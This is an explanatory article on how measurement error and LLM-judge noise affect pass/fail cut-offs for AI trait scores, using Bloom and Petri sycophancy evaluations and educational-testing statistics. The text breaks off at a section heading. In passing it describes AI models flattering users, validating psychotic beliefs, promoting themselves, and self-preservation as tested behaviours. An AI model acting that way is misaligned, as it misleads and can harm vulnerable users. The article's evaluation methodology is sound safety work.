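# Measurement error and grey zones around cut-offs on AI model trait scores

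## What is a trait score, and where does a cut-off enter?

A trait score is a number that describes how strongly or how often an AI model shows a behavioural trait. A common example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. To measure a trait, AI developers and outside researchers usually run many test conversations with the model, have a language model grade the transcripts, and combine the grades into a single number.

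Developers may then act on that figure. A team might decide in advance to train a model further or delay its release if its sycophancy score is too high. This rule needs a cut-off, and because scores contain measurement error, a model that scores close to the cut-off can pass one day and fail the next without having changed. Medicine and educational testing have the same problem with borderline patients and candidates, and AI evaluators can borrow from both fields.

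### How Bloom produces a score

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, released an open-source tool for measuring traits, Bloom, in December 2025. A researcher gives Bloom a description of one behaviour, and Bloom generates test conversations around it and measures how often and how severely the behaviour turns up. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, divide the work into four stages:

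1. Understanding. A language model reads the description, along with any example transcripts that the researcher supplies, and writes a fuller account of what the behaviour looks like and why it matters.
2. Ideation. A model invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. Each specifies a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt (the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation starts).
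3. Rollout. A model plays the user, and any software tools the scenario needs, in a conversation with the model under test. The conversation ends when the behaviour appears or when it reaches a maximum number of turns. One such conversation is a rollout, and its record is the transcript.
4. Judgment. A judge model reads each transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour the tested model showed. This is the behaviour presence score. A "meta-judge" then writes a report on the whole set of rollouts, which evaluators call a suite.

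One behaviour in the published benchmark is delusional sycophancy, in which a model validates and worsens a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of bringing the conversation back to reality. For example, a model might play along with a user who claims to talk telepathically with a pet. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on this behaviour in five-turn conversations, running three suites of 100 rollouts for each model. They used Claude Opus 4.1 for every stage of the pipeline.

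The elicitation rate reduces 100 presence scores to one number, the share of rollouts that scored 7 or more. On Anthropic's chart of the results, the rate for delusional sycophancy is 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 2% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Bloom also reports the average presence score, which can rank models differently from the elicitation rate. Suppose the judge gives one model a 6 on every transcript, so its average is 6 and its elicitation rate is zero. Another model gets a 10 on ten transcripts out of 100 and a 1 on the rest, for an average of 1.9 and an elicitation rate of 10%. A team that worries about rare but severe failures will prefer the elicitation rate. However, the rate ignores the difference between a 1 and a 6, and it depends entirely on which scores reach 7.

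Both numbers depend on the test setup as well as the model. Bloom generates new scenarios each time it runs, guided by a configuration file called the seed, which holds the behaviour description, the examples and the choice of models for each stage. Gupta and colleagues ask users to always cite a Bloom result with its seed.

They also concede that the true rate of a behaviour in a model is generally unknown, so they couldn't check Bloom's rates directly. Instead, for each of ten odd behaviours, they compared an ordinary Claude model with a copy whose system prompt told it to show the behaviour. Bloom separated the two in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model turned out to promote itself about as much as the altered one. This is decent evidence that Bloom detects large differences, such as the one between near 0% and around 70% for defending the dignity of inanimate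 objects. It is much weaker evidence that Bloom detects the small differences that matter near a cut-off, such as the one between 10% and 12%.

### Bloom in 2026

Bloom has since changed hands along with Petri, a sister tool that tests a model for many kinds of misbehaviour at once. Anthropic passed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, and integrated Bloom with Petri's third version. Mitchell (2026) reported the handover on 8 May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so judge-scored transcripts already inform a major developer's assessments of its models.

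Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* documents the current version, which keeps the understanding and ideation stages and uses Petri for the rest. An "auditor" model plays the user, the "target" is the model under test, and the judge still scores from 1 to 10. Two changes matter for cut-offs.

In Meridian Labs' *Pipeline*, the rubric for each behaviour describes the scores in four bands: 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–10. The cut-off of 7 comes from the 2025 version, where Gupta and colleagues treated 7 to 10 as the high range when they compared judges with humans. A team that applies this cut-off to the new rubric will split the 5–7 band, counting a 7 as a case of sycophancy and a 5 as a non-case even though the same description covers both.

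Users can also now keep a set of scenarios and run each one several times. Meridian Labs' *Evaluation* gives the mean as the default way to combine the repeated scores, with the median, mode and maximum as alternatives. The choice can determine whether a scenario's combined score reaches the cut-off. If five runs of one scenario score 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8 (invented numbers), the mean is 6.6, which is below a cut-off of 7, but the median and mode are 7 and the maximum is 8.

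### Two cut-offs

A rule such as "retrain the model if more than 10% of rollouts show sycophancy" contains two cut-offs. The transcript cut-off is the score at which a single transcript counts as showing the trait. The intervention cut-off, here 10%, is the value of the model's overall score beyond which someone must act. Bloom sets the transcript cut-off at 7 but sets no intervention cut-off, so the user has to choose one. That choice depends on how much harm the trait does and on the downsides of retraining or delay, which an evaluation tool can't determine.

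Error enters at both cut-offs. At the transcript cut-off, the judge may give a 6 to a conversation that it would score 7 on another reading. Gupta and colleagues found that some judge models are far more inconsistent in this way than others. In a suite of 100 rollouts, each such change moves the elicitation rate by one percentage point. The intervention cut-off is also subject to sampling error. Another suite from the same seed would contain different scenarios and conversations, so the number of cases would differ even if the judge were perfectly consistent. Scenarios of moderate strength are the least stable, because repeating one may or may not produce a case.

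### Observed score, true score and bias

Educational testing has precise terms for all this. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, begin with the observed score, the number that one run of a measurement procedure returns. The true score is the average that endless repetitions of the procedure would give. Random error is the gap between the two:

X = T + E

Here X is the observed score, T the true score and E the random error, which averages out to zero over the repetitions. Lee and Harris warn against reading the "true" score as the real amount of the trait. It is only the average observed score over the repetitions, and that average can be wrong.

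When T is wrong, the cause is bias, an error that pushes every repetition in the same direction. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability*, which applies the same theory to AI evaluation, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong. A judge that scores ordinary politeness as sycophancy has the same kind of error. This bias is part of T, so running the suite again will neither reveal nor reduce it.

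Whether an error counts as bias or random error depends on how a "repetition" is defined. Lee and Harris leave that definition to the investigator, who should base it on how they want to use the score. For a Bloom-style suite, there are at least four ways to define a repetition.

| What changes in each repetition | What counts as random error | What stays hidden in the true score |
|---|---|---|
| The same judge grades the same transcripts again | The judge's wavering | The luck of these conversations and scenarios; the judge's bias |
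| New conversations from the same scenarios | Also the variation between conversations | The choice of scenarios; the judge's bias |
| New scenarios from the same seed | Also the choice of scenarios | The seed; the judge's bias |
| New scenarios and a different judge | Also the differences between judges | The seed; any bias that the judges share |

A developer who wants to know how a model behaves in general should account for everything in the middle column of the last row. Having the judge grade the old transcripts again will give a small error, but that error only reflects how much the judge's grades vary on those transcripts.

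Random errors by the judge can also bias a score that counts cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 transcripts in a suite deserve a 6 and 8 deserve a 7, and that the judge moves a quarter of each group across the cut-off between them by chance. Five transcripts move up and two move down, so the elicitation rate rises by three points. The judge was as likely to score each transcript too high as too low, but the total is biased because more transcripts lay just below the cut-off than just above it. The same errors would have cancelled out in the average presence score.

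### The standard error of measurement

The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical size of E. Formally, it is the standard deviation of observed scores around the true score over repetitions. Testers usually estimate it from two quantities:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores across the pupils, models or transcripts being measured. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variance in those scores that comes from differences in true score. The formula follows because random errors do not correlate with true scores, so the variance of X is the variance of T plus the variance of E. The error variance is therefore the total variance times (1 − reliability), and the SEM is its square root.

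In an invented example, a judge grades a large pile of transcripts twice. The scores have an SD of 2 points, and the two gradings correlate at 0.75, which is the estimate of reliability. The total variance is 4, of which 3 is real and 1 is error, so the SEM is 2 × √0.25 = 1 point. A transcript with a true score of 7 would then often be graded 6 and not count toward the elicitation rate.

The same formula works for whole models. In the Stanford chapter's example, models on a benchmark have scores with an SD of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. That gives an SEM of about 1.6 points and a 95% interval of roughly 3.2 points on either side of each score.

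A high reliability does not guarantee a small error, because reliability depends on how varied the group is. With the SEM fixed at 1 point, reliability is 0.89 for a set of transcripts with an SD of 3 but 0.36 for a set with an SD of 1.25, though the judge is equally precise on both. The formula also assumes that the repetitions are strictly parallel. According to Lee and Harris, people often ignore this assumption in practice, and the consequences are relatively unknown. The SEM also usually varies along the scale, so the relevant figure for a decision at a cut-off is the conditional SEM, which is the SEM at that score level. An overall SEM from a suite full of transcripts that are easy to score as 1 may well understate it.

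A team can also skip the formula and repeat the whole measurement. Gupta and colleagues run three suites per model and report the standard deviation of the three rates, which is a direct but rough estimate of the SEM for that model. If the rates vary normally, the true SEM could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed figure. Educational testers seldom repeat a test this way, because it doubles the testing time and assumes that pupils neither remember the first test nor tire during the second. A model with fixed weights and no memory between conversations isn't affected by earlier tests.

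### Why the SEM is not the standard error of a mean

People often confuse the SEM with the standard error of a mean, which is the SD divided by the square root of the number of observations. With an SD of 2 points and 100 independent rollouts, the standard error of the average presence score is 2 ÷ √100 = 0.2 points. In the same invented data, the SEM of a single transcript's score was 1 point.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different errors. The SEM of 1 point is the typical distance between the judge's score for one transcript and that transcript's true score. The standard error of 0.2 is the typical distance between the average score of these 100 rollouts and the average over all the rollouts the same seed could have produced. Real differences between transcripts are signal when grading a transcript but noise when grading the model, since another draw of scenarios would have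 given a different mix.

When the score is the model's average and each repetition uses a fresh suite with the same seed and judge, the standard error of the mean is the SEM of that average. It still leaves out error from anything the repetitions hold fixed, including the judge's bias, and adding rollouts doesn't change that.

### An invented case: 12 rollouts out of 100

Suppose a developer tests a new model for sycophancy before release (all numbers here are invented). The suite has 100 rollouts, the judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the transcript cut-off is 7. The developer has decided to retrain the model or delay its release if more than 10% of rollouts show the trait. In this test, 12 of the 100 rollouts do.

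The model fails because 12% is more than 10%, but it would have passed, at exactly 10%, if the judge had given two of those twelve transcripts a 6 instead of a 7. The developer knows X, which is 12%, but not T. If T is 9%, the error is +3 points and the developer is about to retrain a model that belongs below the cut-off. If T is 14%, the verdict is correct despite an error of −2 points. And if the judge tends to mistake courtesy for sycophancy, T itself is too high, and the suite could return 12% every time even though the model is less sycophantic than that.

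## How likely is a score near the cut-off to give the wrong verdict?

In the invented case, 12 of 100 rollouts showed sycophancy, and the failing verdict is wrong if the model's true score is 10% or less. The developer can't observe the true score but can calculate how often a model with a given true score would get the wrong verdict, and how often two runs of the suite would give different verdicts.

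### The chance of a wrong verdict

Take a model whose true score is above the intervention cut-off by a distance d. The model ought to fail, and it passes only if random error pulls the observed score down by more than d. If the errors follow a normal distribution, with the SEM as its standard deviation, the probability of a wrong verdict is

p = Φ(−d / SEM)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Because that distribution is symmetric, the formula also gives the chance that a model fails when its true score is d below the cut-off.

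Two runs disagree when one gives the right verdict and the other gives the wrong one. This can happen in two orders, each with probability p(1 − p), so

chance of disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

The second formula assumes that the errors in the two runs are independent of each other.

| Distance from true score to cut-off | Chance of a wrong verdict | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SEM | 31% | 43% |
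| 1 SEM | 16% | 27% |
| 2 SEM | 2% | 4% |

The risk of a wrong verdict falls quickly as the true score moves away from the cut-off. Two runs disagree most often, 50% of the time, when the true score is exactly on the cut-off, because each run is then equally likely to land on either side. Agreement between two runs is weaker evidence than it may seem, since both give the wrong verdict about 10% of the time when the true score is half an SEM from the cut-off.

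A "wrong" verdict here is one that contradicts the true score, so neither formula accounts for judge bias.

### The same calculation for an elicitation rate

An elicitation rate comes from a count of cases, so its error follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. If each of n rollouts has the same independent chance π of showing the trait, then

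SEM = √(π(1 − π) / n)

Suppose the model in the invented case has a true rate of 12%. With 100 rollouts, the SEM is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100), or about 3.25 percentage points. The true rate is 2 points, or 0.6 SEM, above the cut-off, so the chance of a wrong verdict is 27% by the normal formula.

The exact binomial answer is higher, at 33%. The model passes with 10 cases and fails with 11, so the boundary to use in the normal formula is 10.5, 1.5 points from the true rate. With that distance, the formula gives 32%. For a suite of this size, it is simpler to use the exact binomial, which any spreadsheet can calculate.

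A model that should fail therefore passes one run in three, and two runs give different verdicts 44% of the time. The next table repeats the exact calculation for other invented true rates, with the same 100 rollouts and rule.

| True rate (invented) | Correct verdict | Chance of a wrong verdict | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Pass | 1% | 2% |
| 8% | Pass | 18% | 29% |
| 9% | Pass | 29% | 41% |
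| 10% | Pass | 42% | 49% |
| 12% | Fail | 33% | 44% |
| 15% | Fail | 10% | 18% |
| 20% | Fail | 1% | 1% |

How the rule treats a score exactly at the cut-off has a large effect on the error rates. Models at 8% and 12% are equally far from the cut-off, but the first gets a wrong verdict 18% of the time and the second 33%, mainly because a result of exactly 10 cases counts as a pass. If the rule said "10% or more" instead of "more than 10%", the error rates would be 28% and 23%.

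All of this assumes that each rollout is an independent draw with a fresh scenario. A team that reruns the same scenarios will see less variation between runs. In the extreme case, 12 of 100 scenarios always produce sycophancy and the other 88 never do, so every run returns 12%. That score still depends on which 100 scenarios the team happened to choose.

Rollouts that resemble each other have the opposite effect, because they carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports that standard errors on popular benchmarks can more than triple when the calculation accounts for groups of related questions. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested language models in games, using repeated trials that shared a prompt and a game history. Accounting for this made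 the intervals a median of 4.1 times wider. If similar scenarios only doubled the SEM in the invented case, to 6.5 points, a model with a true rate of 12% would pass about 40% of the time.

### What 12 cases in 100 imply about the true rate

In practice, the developer observes a rate of 12% and wants to know which true rates are compatible with it. The textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives a 95% interval of 5.6% to 18.4%. This method works badly for low rates. A model with no sycophantic responses in 100 rollouts would get an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model is never sycophantic.

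The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating a separate standard error for each candidate true rate. A candidate belongs in the interval if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of that candidate's own standard errors. For a candidate of 7.0%, the standard error is 2.55 points, and the observed 12% is 1.96 standard errors above it. For a candidate of 19.8%, the standard error is 3.98 points, and 12% is 1.96 standard errors below it. These are the two ends of the interval, and they come from solving a quadratic equation:

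(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed rate, n is the number of rollouts and z = 1.96. The interval is 7.0% to 19.8% for 12 cases in 100 rollouts, and 0% to 3.7% for no cases in 100.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes the Wilson interval as an improvement, particularly for small samples, on the textbook method based on the central limit theorem (CLT). *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several kinds of interval on simulated and real evaluation data. For yes-or-no scores, the Wilson interval and the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian alternative, struck the best balance between being narrow and containing the true value. The paper recommends Wilson.

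The 10% cut-off is well inside the Wilson interval of 7.0% to 19.8%, so the invented result doesn't establish which side of the cut-off the model belongs on. The interval assumes independent rollouts, so it is too narrow if the scenarios resemble each other.

### Why the SEM at the cut-off matters more than an average

The binomial formula gives a different SEM at each true rate. With 100 rollouts it is 1.4 points at 2%, 3 points at 10% and 5 points at 50%. These are conditional SEMs. Educational testers have used a version of this formula since the 1950s, when the psychometrician Frederic Lord proposed treating a test as a random sample of questions from a larger pool. As Lee and Harris present it, the conditional SEM for someone who answers x of n questions correctly is

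√(x(n − x) / (n − 1))

With 12 cases in place of correct answers and 100 rollouts in place of questions, Lord's version gives 3.27 cases, almost the same as before. It differs slightly because it corrects for using the observed score in place of the true one.

Lord's formula forms an arch when plotted against the score, highest in the middle and falling to zero at both ends. Lee, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Investigation of Various Reliability Statistics*, checked this against real data. They split an 80-question exam into two matched halves and compared each examinee's two scores. The resulting curve was bumpy but had roughly the same shape.

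An average SEM can therefore differ a lot from the SEM at the cut-off. *Estimation of the Conditional Standard Error of Measurement for Stratified Tests* (Livingston, 1981) describes the usual pass/fail exam, in which most people get 80–90% of the questions right but the pass mark is around 60–70%. On a 100-question test, Lord's formula gives an SEM of 3.6 questions at 85 correct and 4.8 at 65, so an average that mostly reflects strong candidates will understate the error for borderline ones. The gap isn't always large. *Conditional SEMs (csem1 report)*, part of the documentation for the test-analysis program Lertap, shows a 60-question test with an overall SEM of 3.23 and a conditional SEM at the pass mark of 3.36 or 3.65, depending on the method.

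Trait suites are prone to the same problem when most models rarely show the trait. Suppose nine models have a true rate of 2% and one has a true rate of 12% (invented numbers again). The overall SEM, which is the square root of the average error variance, is 1.7 points. If we use this SEM for the model at 12%, we estimate a 19% risk of a wrong verdict, but the exact risk is 33%.

The National Council on Measurement in Education's training module *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025) reprints a professional standard for educational testing under which testers should report the standard error of measurement "in the vicinity of each cut score". Under the next standard, they should also estimate how many examinees would get the same classification if tested twice.

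### Why the number of wrong verdicts depends on which models the team tests

A suite with the same SEM at every score level can produce ten times as many wrong verdicts in one group of models as in another. Suppose a developer runs the 100-rollout suite on two groups of 100 models and applies the 10% rule (all numbers invented). In the first group, 90 models have a true rate of 2% and 10 have a true rate of 12%. Models at 2% almost never reach the 11 cases needed to fail, so the wrong verdicts come from the ten models at 12%, about three of which pass. In the second group, 50 models have a true rate of 9% and 50 have a true rate of 12%, and the suite gives about 31 wrong verdicts.

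Testers use two measures to summarise how reliable verdicts are. Classification accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the verdict the true score would give. Classification consistency is the share of models that would get the same verdict from two independent runs. Lee and Harris also describe kappa, which adjusts consistency for agreement expected by chance. Kappa runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement.

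| Measure | 90 models at 2%, 10 at 12% (invented) | 50 models at 9%, 50 at 12% (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 97% | 69% |
| Classification consistency | 96% | 57% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.14 |

The composition of the group also affects how to interpret a single score. In the first group, a model that scores 12% almost certainly has a true rate of 12%, because a model with a true rate of 2% would hardly ever produce 12 cases. In the second group, a model with the same score has a 38% chance of having a true rate of 9%, in which case the failing verdict is wrong. The formula Φ(−d / SEM) can't give this probability, because it takes the true score as known and doesn't include how common each true score is.

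AI developers' models may well cluster around a cut-off. A team that retrains a model until it passes, and then stops, will tend to produce models with true rates near the 10% cut-off. Classification accuracy measured on a varied set of older models would overstate the accuracy for these models.

On real exams, many verdicts can change with the choice of questions, even when the test is fairly reliable. In the 80-question exam that Lee and colleagues split, each 40-question half had a reliability of about 0.87, and about 30% of examinees passed. The two halves gave the same verdict for 87% of a sample of 3,000 examinees, so about one in eight passed one half and failed the other. Most of Lee and colleagues' estimates of classification accuracy were around 0.89 or 0.90. On another exam, with 31 questions per half, a reliability of about 0.73 and a pass rate near 50%, the halves agreed for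 only 77% of examinees. All the examinees answered both halves in one sitting, so these differences came only from the choice of questions. Changes in mood or fatigue between two exam dates would have added to them.

### Estimating accuracy and consistency from a single run

Since testers seldom test everyone twice, they usually estimate both measures from one administration. A widely used method comes from Livingston and Lewis (1993), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*. It works for almost any kind of score, because it replaces the actual test with an imaginary one made of right-or-wrong questions. There are four steps:

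1. Estimate the reliability of the scores.
2. Calculate the effective test length, which is the number of equally difficult right-or-wrong questions that would give the same reliability.
3. Fit a smooth distribution to the true scores of the group.
4. For each true score, use the binomial distribution to find the chance of passing a test of that length. Averaging over the distribution of true scores then gives classification accuracy and consistency.

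The formula for the effective test length is

((mean − min)(max − mean) − reliability × SD²) / (SD² × (1 − reliability))

Min and max are the lowest and highest possible scores. Suppose a judge scores transcripts from 1 to 10, with a mean of 4, an SD of 2 and a reliability of 0.75 (invented numbers). The effective length is (3 × 6 − 0.75 × 4) / (4 × 0.25) = 15. For this method, one judge score on one transcript is about as precise as a 15-question quiz.

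The estimates have been accurate on educational tests. *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Test Scores* (1995), the journal article on the method, reports that they were within one percentage point of the actual values in most cases. For the 80-question exam, Lee and colleagues used the method to estimate a consistency of 0.85 to 0.87, depending on which half of the exam they used and what distribution of true scores they assumed. The actual consistency was 0.87.

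AI evaluators can apply the method more easily to transcripts than to models, because it needs a group large enough to estimate a distribution of true scores. One suite supplies 100 transcripts, but a developer may have only a few models. For a single model's elicitation rate, the binomial calculation is more practical.

### Zhu's test with known answers

Estimates from a single run appeal to anyone using a language model as a judge because they don't require known correct answers. But people can easily mistake what these estimates measure, as Zhu (2026) showed in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, using material for which every correct verdict was known in advance.

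Zhu assembled 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten specific claims, such as that a refrigerator's fluid circulates through a closed loop of coils. Each answer contained a random selection of these claims. Zhu replaced most of the missing claims with sentences on closely related points, so that a judge couldn't succeed by looking only at length or topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked each answer for the claims, one by one, and returned usable verdicts for 180 of the 210 answers.

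On those 180 answers, the judge was wrong about 4.7% of the checklist items, and nearly all its errors were lenient. It marked 10.4% of the missing claims as present and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

Zhu then set pass marks of four to seven items and compared three numbers: the share of pass/fail verdicts that matched the known answers, the Livingston–Lewis estimate of accuracy, and the dependability index, a statistic from generalizability theory (an extension of classical test theory). The last two don't require known answers, and for each of them Zhu also calculated the value that an error-free scorer would have obtained on the same 180 answers.

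| Pass mark (items out of 10) | Judge's accuracy against known answers | Dependability index: judge | Dependability index: error-free scorer | Livingston–Lewis accuracy: judge | Livingston–Lewis accuracy: error-free scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

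The judge gave the right verdict on 90–96% of the answers, but its dependability index was between 0.52 and 0.74. The index is not the chance of a correct verdict. Even a scorer that never made a mistake would have got only 0.54 at a pass mark of six, where the judge's index was slightly above 0.5.

The dependability index is so low because it isn't a probability. It compares average squared distances from the pass mark:

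dependability index = average of (true score − pass mark)² / average of (observed score − pass mark)²

As an invented example, suppose true scores are normally distributed around the pass mark with an SD of 1, and the errors also have an SD of 1. The index is then 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, although 75% of verdicts are correct. The index falls as the pass mark approaches the average score, because the distances in the numerator shrink while the error in the denominator stays the same. Zhu's judge awarded about six items on average, and its index was lowest at a pass mark of six.

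The Livingston–Lewis method treats the ten checklist items as a sample from a larger pool and estimates the probability that a verdict matches the one the whole pool would give. Someone checking the judge would want a different probability, because by this standard even a perfect scorer gives some wrong verdicts, since a different set of ten items might have passed different answers. The error-free scorer gets only 75–85% of verdicts right, and the judge is within four percentage points of it at every pass mark.

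Livingston–Lewis is still useful for AI evaluation when a developer wants to know whether a verdict would stay the same with a new set of scenarios. The choice of scenarios should then count as error, and the method treats test questions the same way. To find out whether the judge graded these particular transcripts correctly, the developer needs transcripts with trustworthy labels.

### Why a reliability coefficient can describe the test material

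Zhu found the same problem with KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient for right-or-wrong items that is high when answers that satisfy one checklist item also tend to satisfy the others. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free verdicts, so the 0.52 reflects a property of the answers, not the judge's reliability.

All the verdicts come from one judge using one prompt, so there is nothing to compare the judge with. KR-20 divides the variation in scores among answers, checklist items and a remainder, and the judge's errors are mixed into all three. If the judge overrates a whole answer, that answer looks better than it is. If it accepts the same missing claim in every answer, that checklist item looks easy. Its other mistakes fall into the remainder, where they look like normal variation in which claims each answer contains.

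Some of these errors can raise the coefficient. When Zhu applied errors independently at the judge's actual rates, KR-20 fell to 0.47 on average. The real judge's errors clustered within particular answers and questions, which brought the coefficient back up to 0.52, so its near-perfect match with the error-free value was partly a coincidence.

The variety of the answers matters far more. In a simulation, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.7% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. Reliability (KR-20) rose from 0.01 when all the answers had the same expected quality to 0.68 when they ranged from very poor to very good. A judge with a 20% error rate on varied answers got 0.46, about the same as a judge with a 10% error rate on more uniform ones. Similarly, a sycophancy judge could get a high reliability on transcripts that are either blatantly sycophantic or entirely innocent.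 That figure would be weak evidence of how well it rates transcripts that deserve a 6 or a 7, which most easily affect the elicitation rate.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) interprets reliability in the way Zhu warns against, taking low reliability as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu acknowledges that the paper varies the judge's prompt, which gives some information about the judge itself. But its reliability figure still depends on how varied the samples are. As a safeguard, Zhu suggests also calculating every coefficient on correctly labelled data, to show what a perfect scorer would have got.

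Zhu's mathematical argument is convincing and doesn't depend on which model is the judge. The 90–96% accuracy figures are less likely to carry over to other tasks. They come from a single judge, and the checklist claims appeared word for word in the answers, so the task was closer to spotting a sentence than to assessing behaviour. The figures also leave out the 30 answers without usable verdicts. Counting those as errors lowers accuracy to 77–82%.

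Judges can do much worse on material that requires more interpretation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined how language models score essays, including a set from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. With a pass mark of 600 points, one severe judge put 26% of the essays on the wrong side, even after the researchers corrected its average severity using 100 reference essays. Some of those disagreements may come from errors in the reference scores. Deciding whether a sycophantic reply should score a 6 or a 7 is probably closer to essay marking than to Zhu's checklists.

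## How much of the error comes from the LLM judge?

An LLM judge can add both random error and bias to a trait score. The random error, called judge noise, is the variation in its scores when it grades the same transcript more than once under the same instructions. A developer can measure noise by having the judge regrade the same transcripts, but measuring bias requires a reference standard, such as careful human labels.

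### How much a judge's scores vary

To measure judge noise in Bloom, Gupta and colleagues had several judge models grade 50 transcripts five times each. The Claude models, especially Claude Sonnet 4, almost never changed a score. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially on transcripts about self-preservation and unfaithful reasoning, and they varied more when it graded without extended reasoning. Their variance also rose with the average score, which is awkward for a suite with a transcript cut-off of 7, because GPT-5 was least consistent on the transcripts most likely to count as cases.

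Five gradings give only a rough picture of the noise on any one transcript. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each scored every reply 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. There were two replies to each of 29 tasks, which included coding, writing and ethics questions. The reliability of a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. A reply's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points across repetitions, which gives a 95% margin of about 1.2 points on either side of a single score.

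Suppose the cut-off is 7, a judge's scores for a transcript follow a normal distribution with an SD of 0.6, and the judge rounds them to whole numbers. A transcript with an average of 7 would get a 6 or lower about one time in five. A transcript with an average of 8 would do so less than one time in 100.

The margin is more useful here than the reliability figures, which are low partly because nearly all the replies in the study were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4. But a judge that gives mostly 9s and 10s has little room to vary upwards, so the margin may be too small for scores around 6 and 7.

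Both of Yagubyan's judges are also small, old OpenAI models, and Yagubyan names replication with other providers' models as the main next step. Given how much Claude and GPT-5 differed in Bloom's test, a developer can't assume a margin of 1.2 points for a current judge. Having that judge grade a few dozen transcripts several times would give a better estimate at little expense.

### Temperature and majority votes

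The simplest way to reduce judge noise is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. Yagubyan tested this on a different task, in which the judge chose the better of two replies. At the default temperature of 1.0, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the judge's own majority verdict on the same question. At temperature 0, the share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

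Temperature 0 should in theory remove the variation, but GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 questions, and on one of them its verdicts split evenly. Yagubyan suspects small rounding differences in the provider's computations, which can depend on how its servers group requests. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) also found that GPT-4o Mini's scores varied at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed in *MÖVE*, their benchmark of language models for the German public sector. Some judges can't be set to temperature 0, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model that only runs at 1.0.

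A temperature of 0 can also hide how close a decision was. Suppose a judge at normal temperature gives a transcript a 7 in 55% of gradings and a 6 in the other 45%. At temperature 0, it may return a 7 every time. The developer then can't tell from repeated gradings that the transcript was borderline, and if 6 is the better score, the error repeats in every run.

Another option is to ask the judge several times and take the majority verdict. Yagubyan calculated that 86.6% of the time, a single vote gives the same verdict as the majority of all 50 trials.

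| Questions | Votes for a 90% match | Votes for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 on which the judges rarely changed their verdict | 1 | 3 |
| 15 on which they changed it at least 10% of the time | 15 | More than 50 |

The paper's abstract mentions 15 votes for the difficult questions, but in its detailed results, 15 votes achieve only a 90% match on them. The averages over all questions are therefore too optimistic for borderline cases. These figures come from choices between two replies, so they don't directly show how many gradings a 1–10 score needs. They also measure stability, and the majority of 50 verdicts can still be wrong. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

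### Which verdicts change

Most of the changes in verdict in Yagubyan's study came from about half of the questions. On the 15 difficult ones, an average of 23.6% of verdicts differed from the majority, compared with 2.9% on the other 14. Some difference is inevitable, since Yagubyan sorted the questions by how often the verdicts changed. But GPT-4o-mini's verdicts never changed on 8 questions and GPT-4.1-mini's never changed on 10, so the noise was not spread evenly.

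Decision models are classifier-like judges that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared one called Jev with ordinary language-model judges on rubrics from seven benchmarks. When Jev was asked for the probability that the answer to a question was yes, the verdict switched from no to yes at 0.5.

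These probabilities usually change little between runs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 questions twice to each of several decision models. One model returned identical probabilities both times. For the others, the average change was between 0.007 and 0.039, and the largest single change was 0.111. A change that large can reverse a verdict that started at 0.55, but not one that started at 0.8.

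The same applies to 1–10 scores near the transcript cut-off, although language-model judges may be less orderly than decision models. They usually write out their reasoning before giving a score, and two gradings of one transcript could emphasise different parts of the conversation and differ by several points.

### Why averages hardly move

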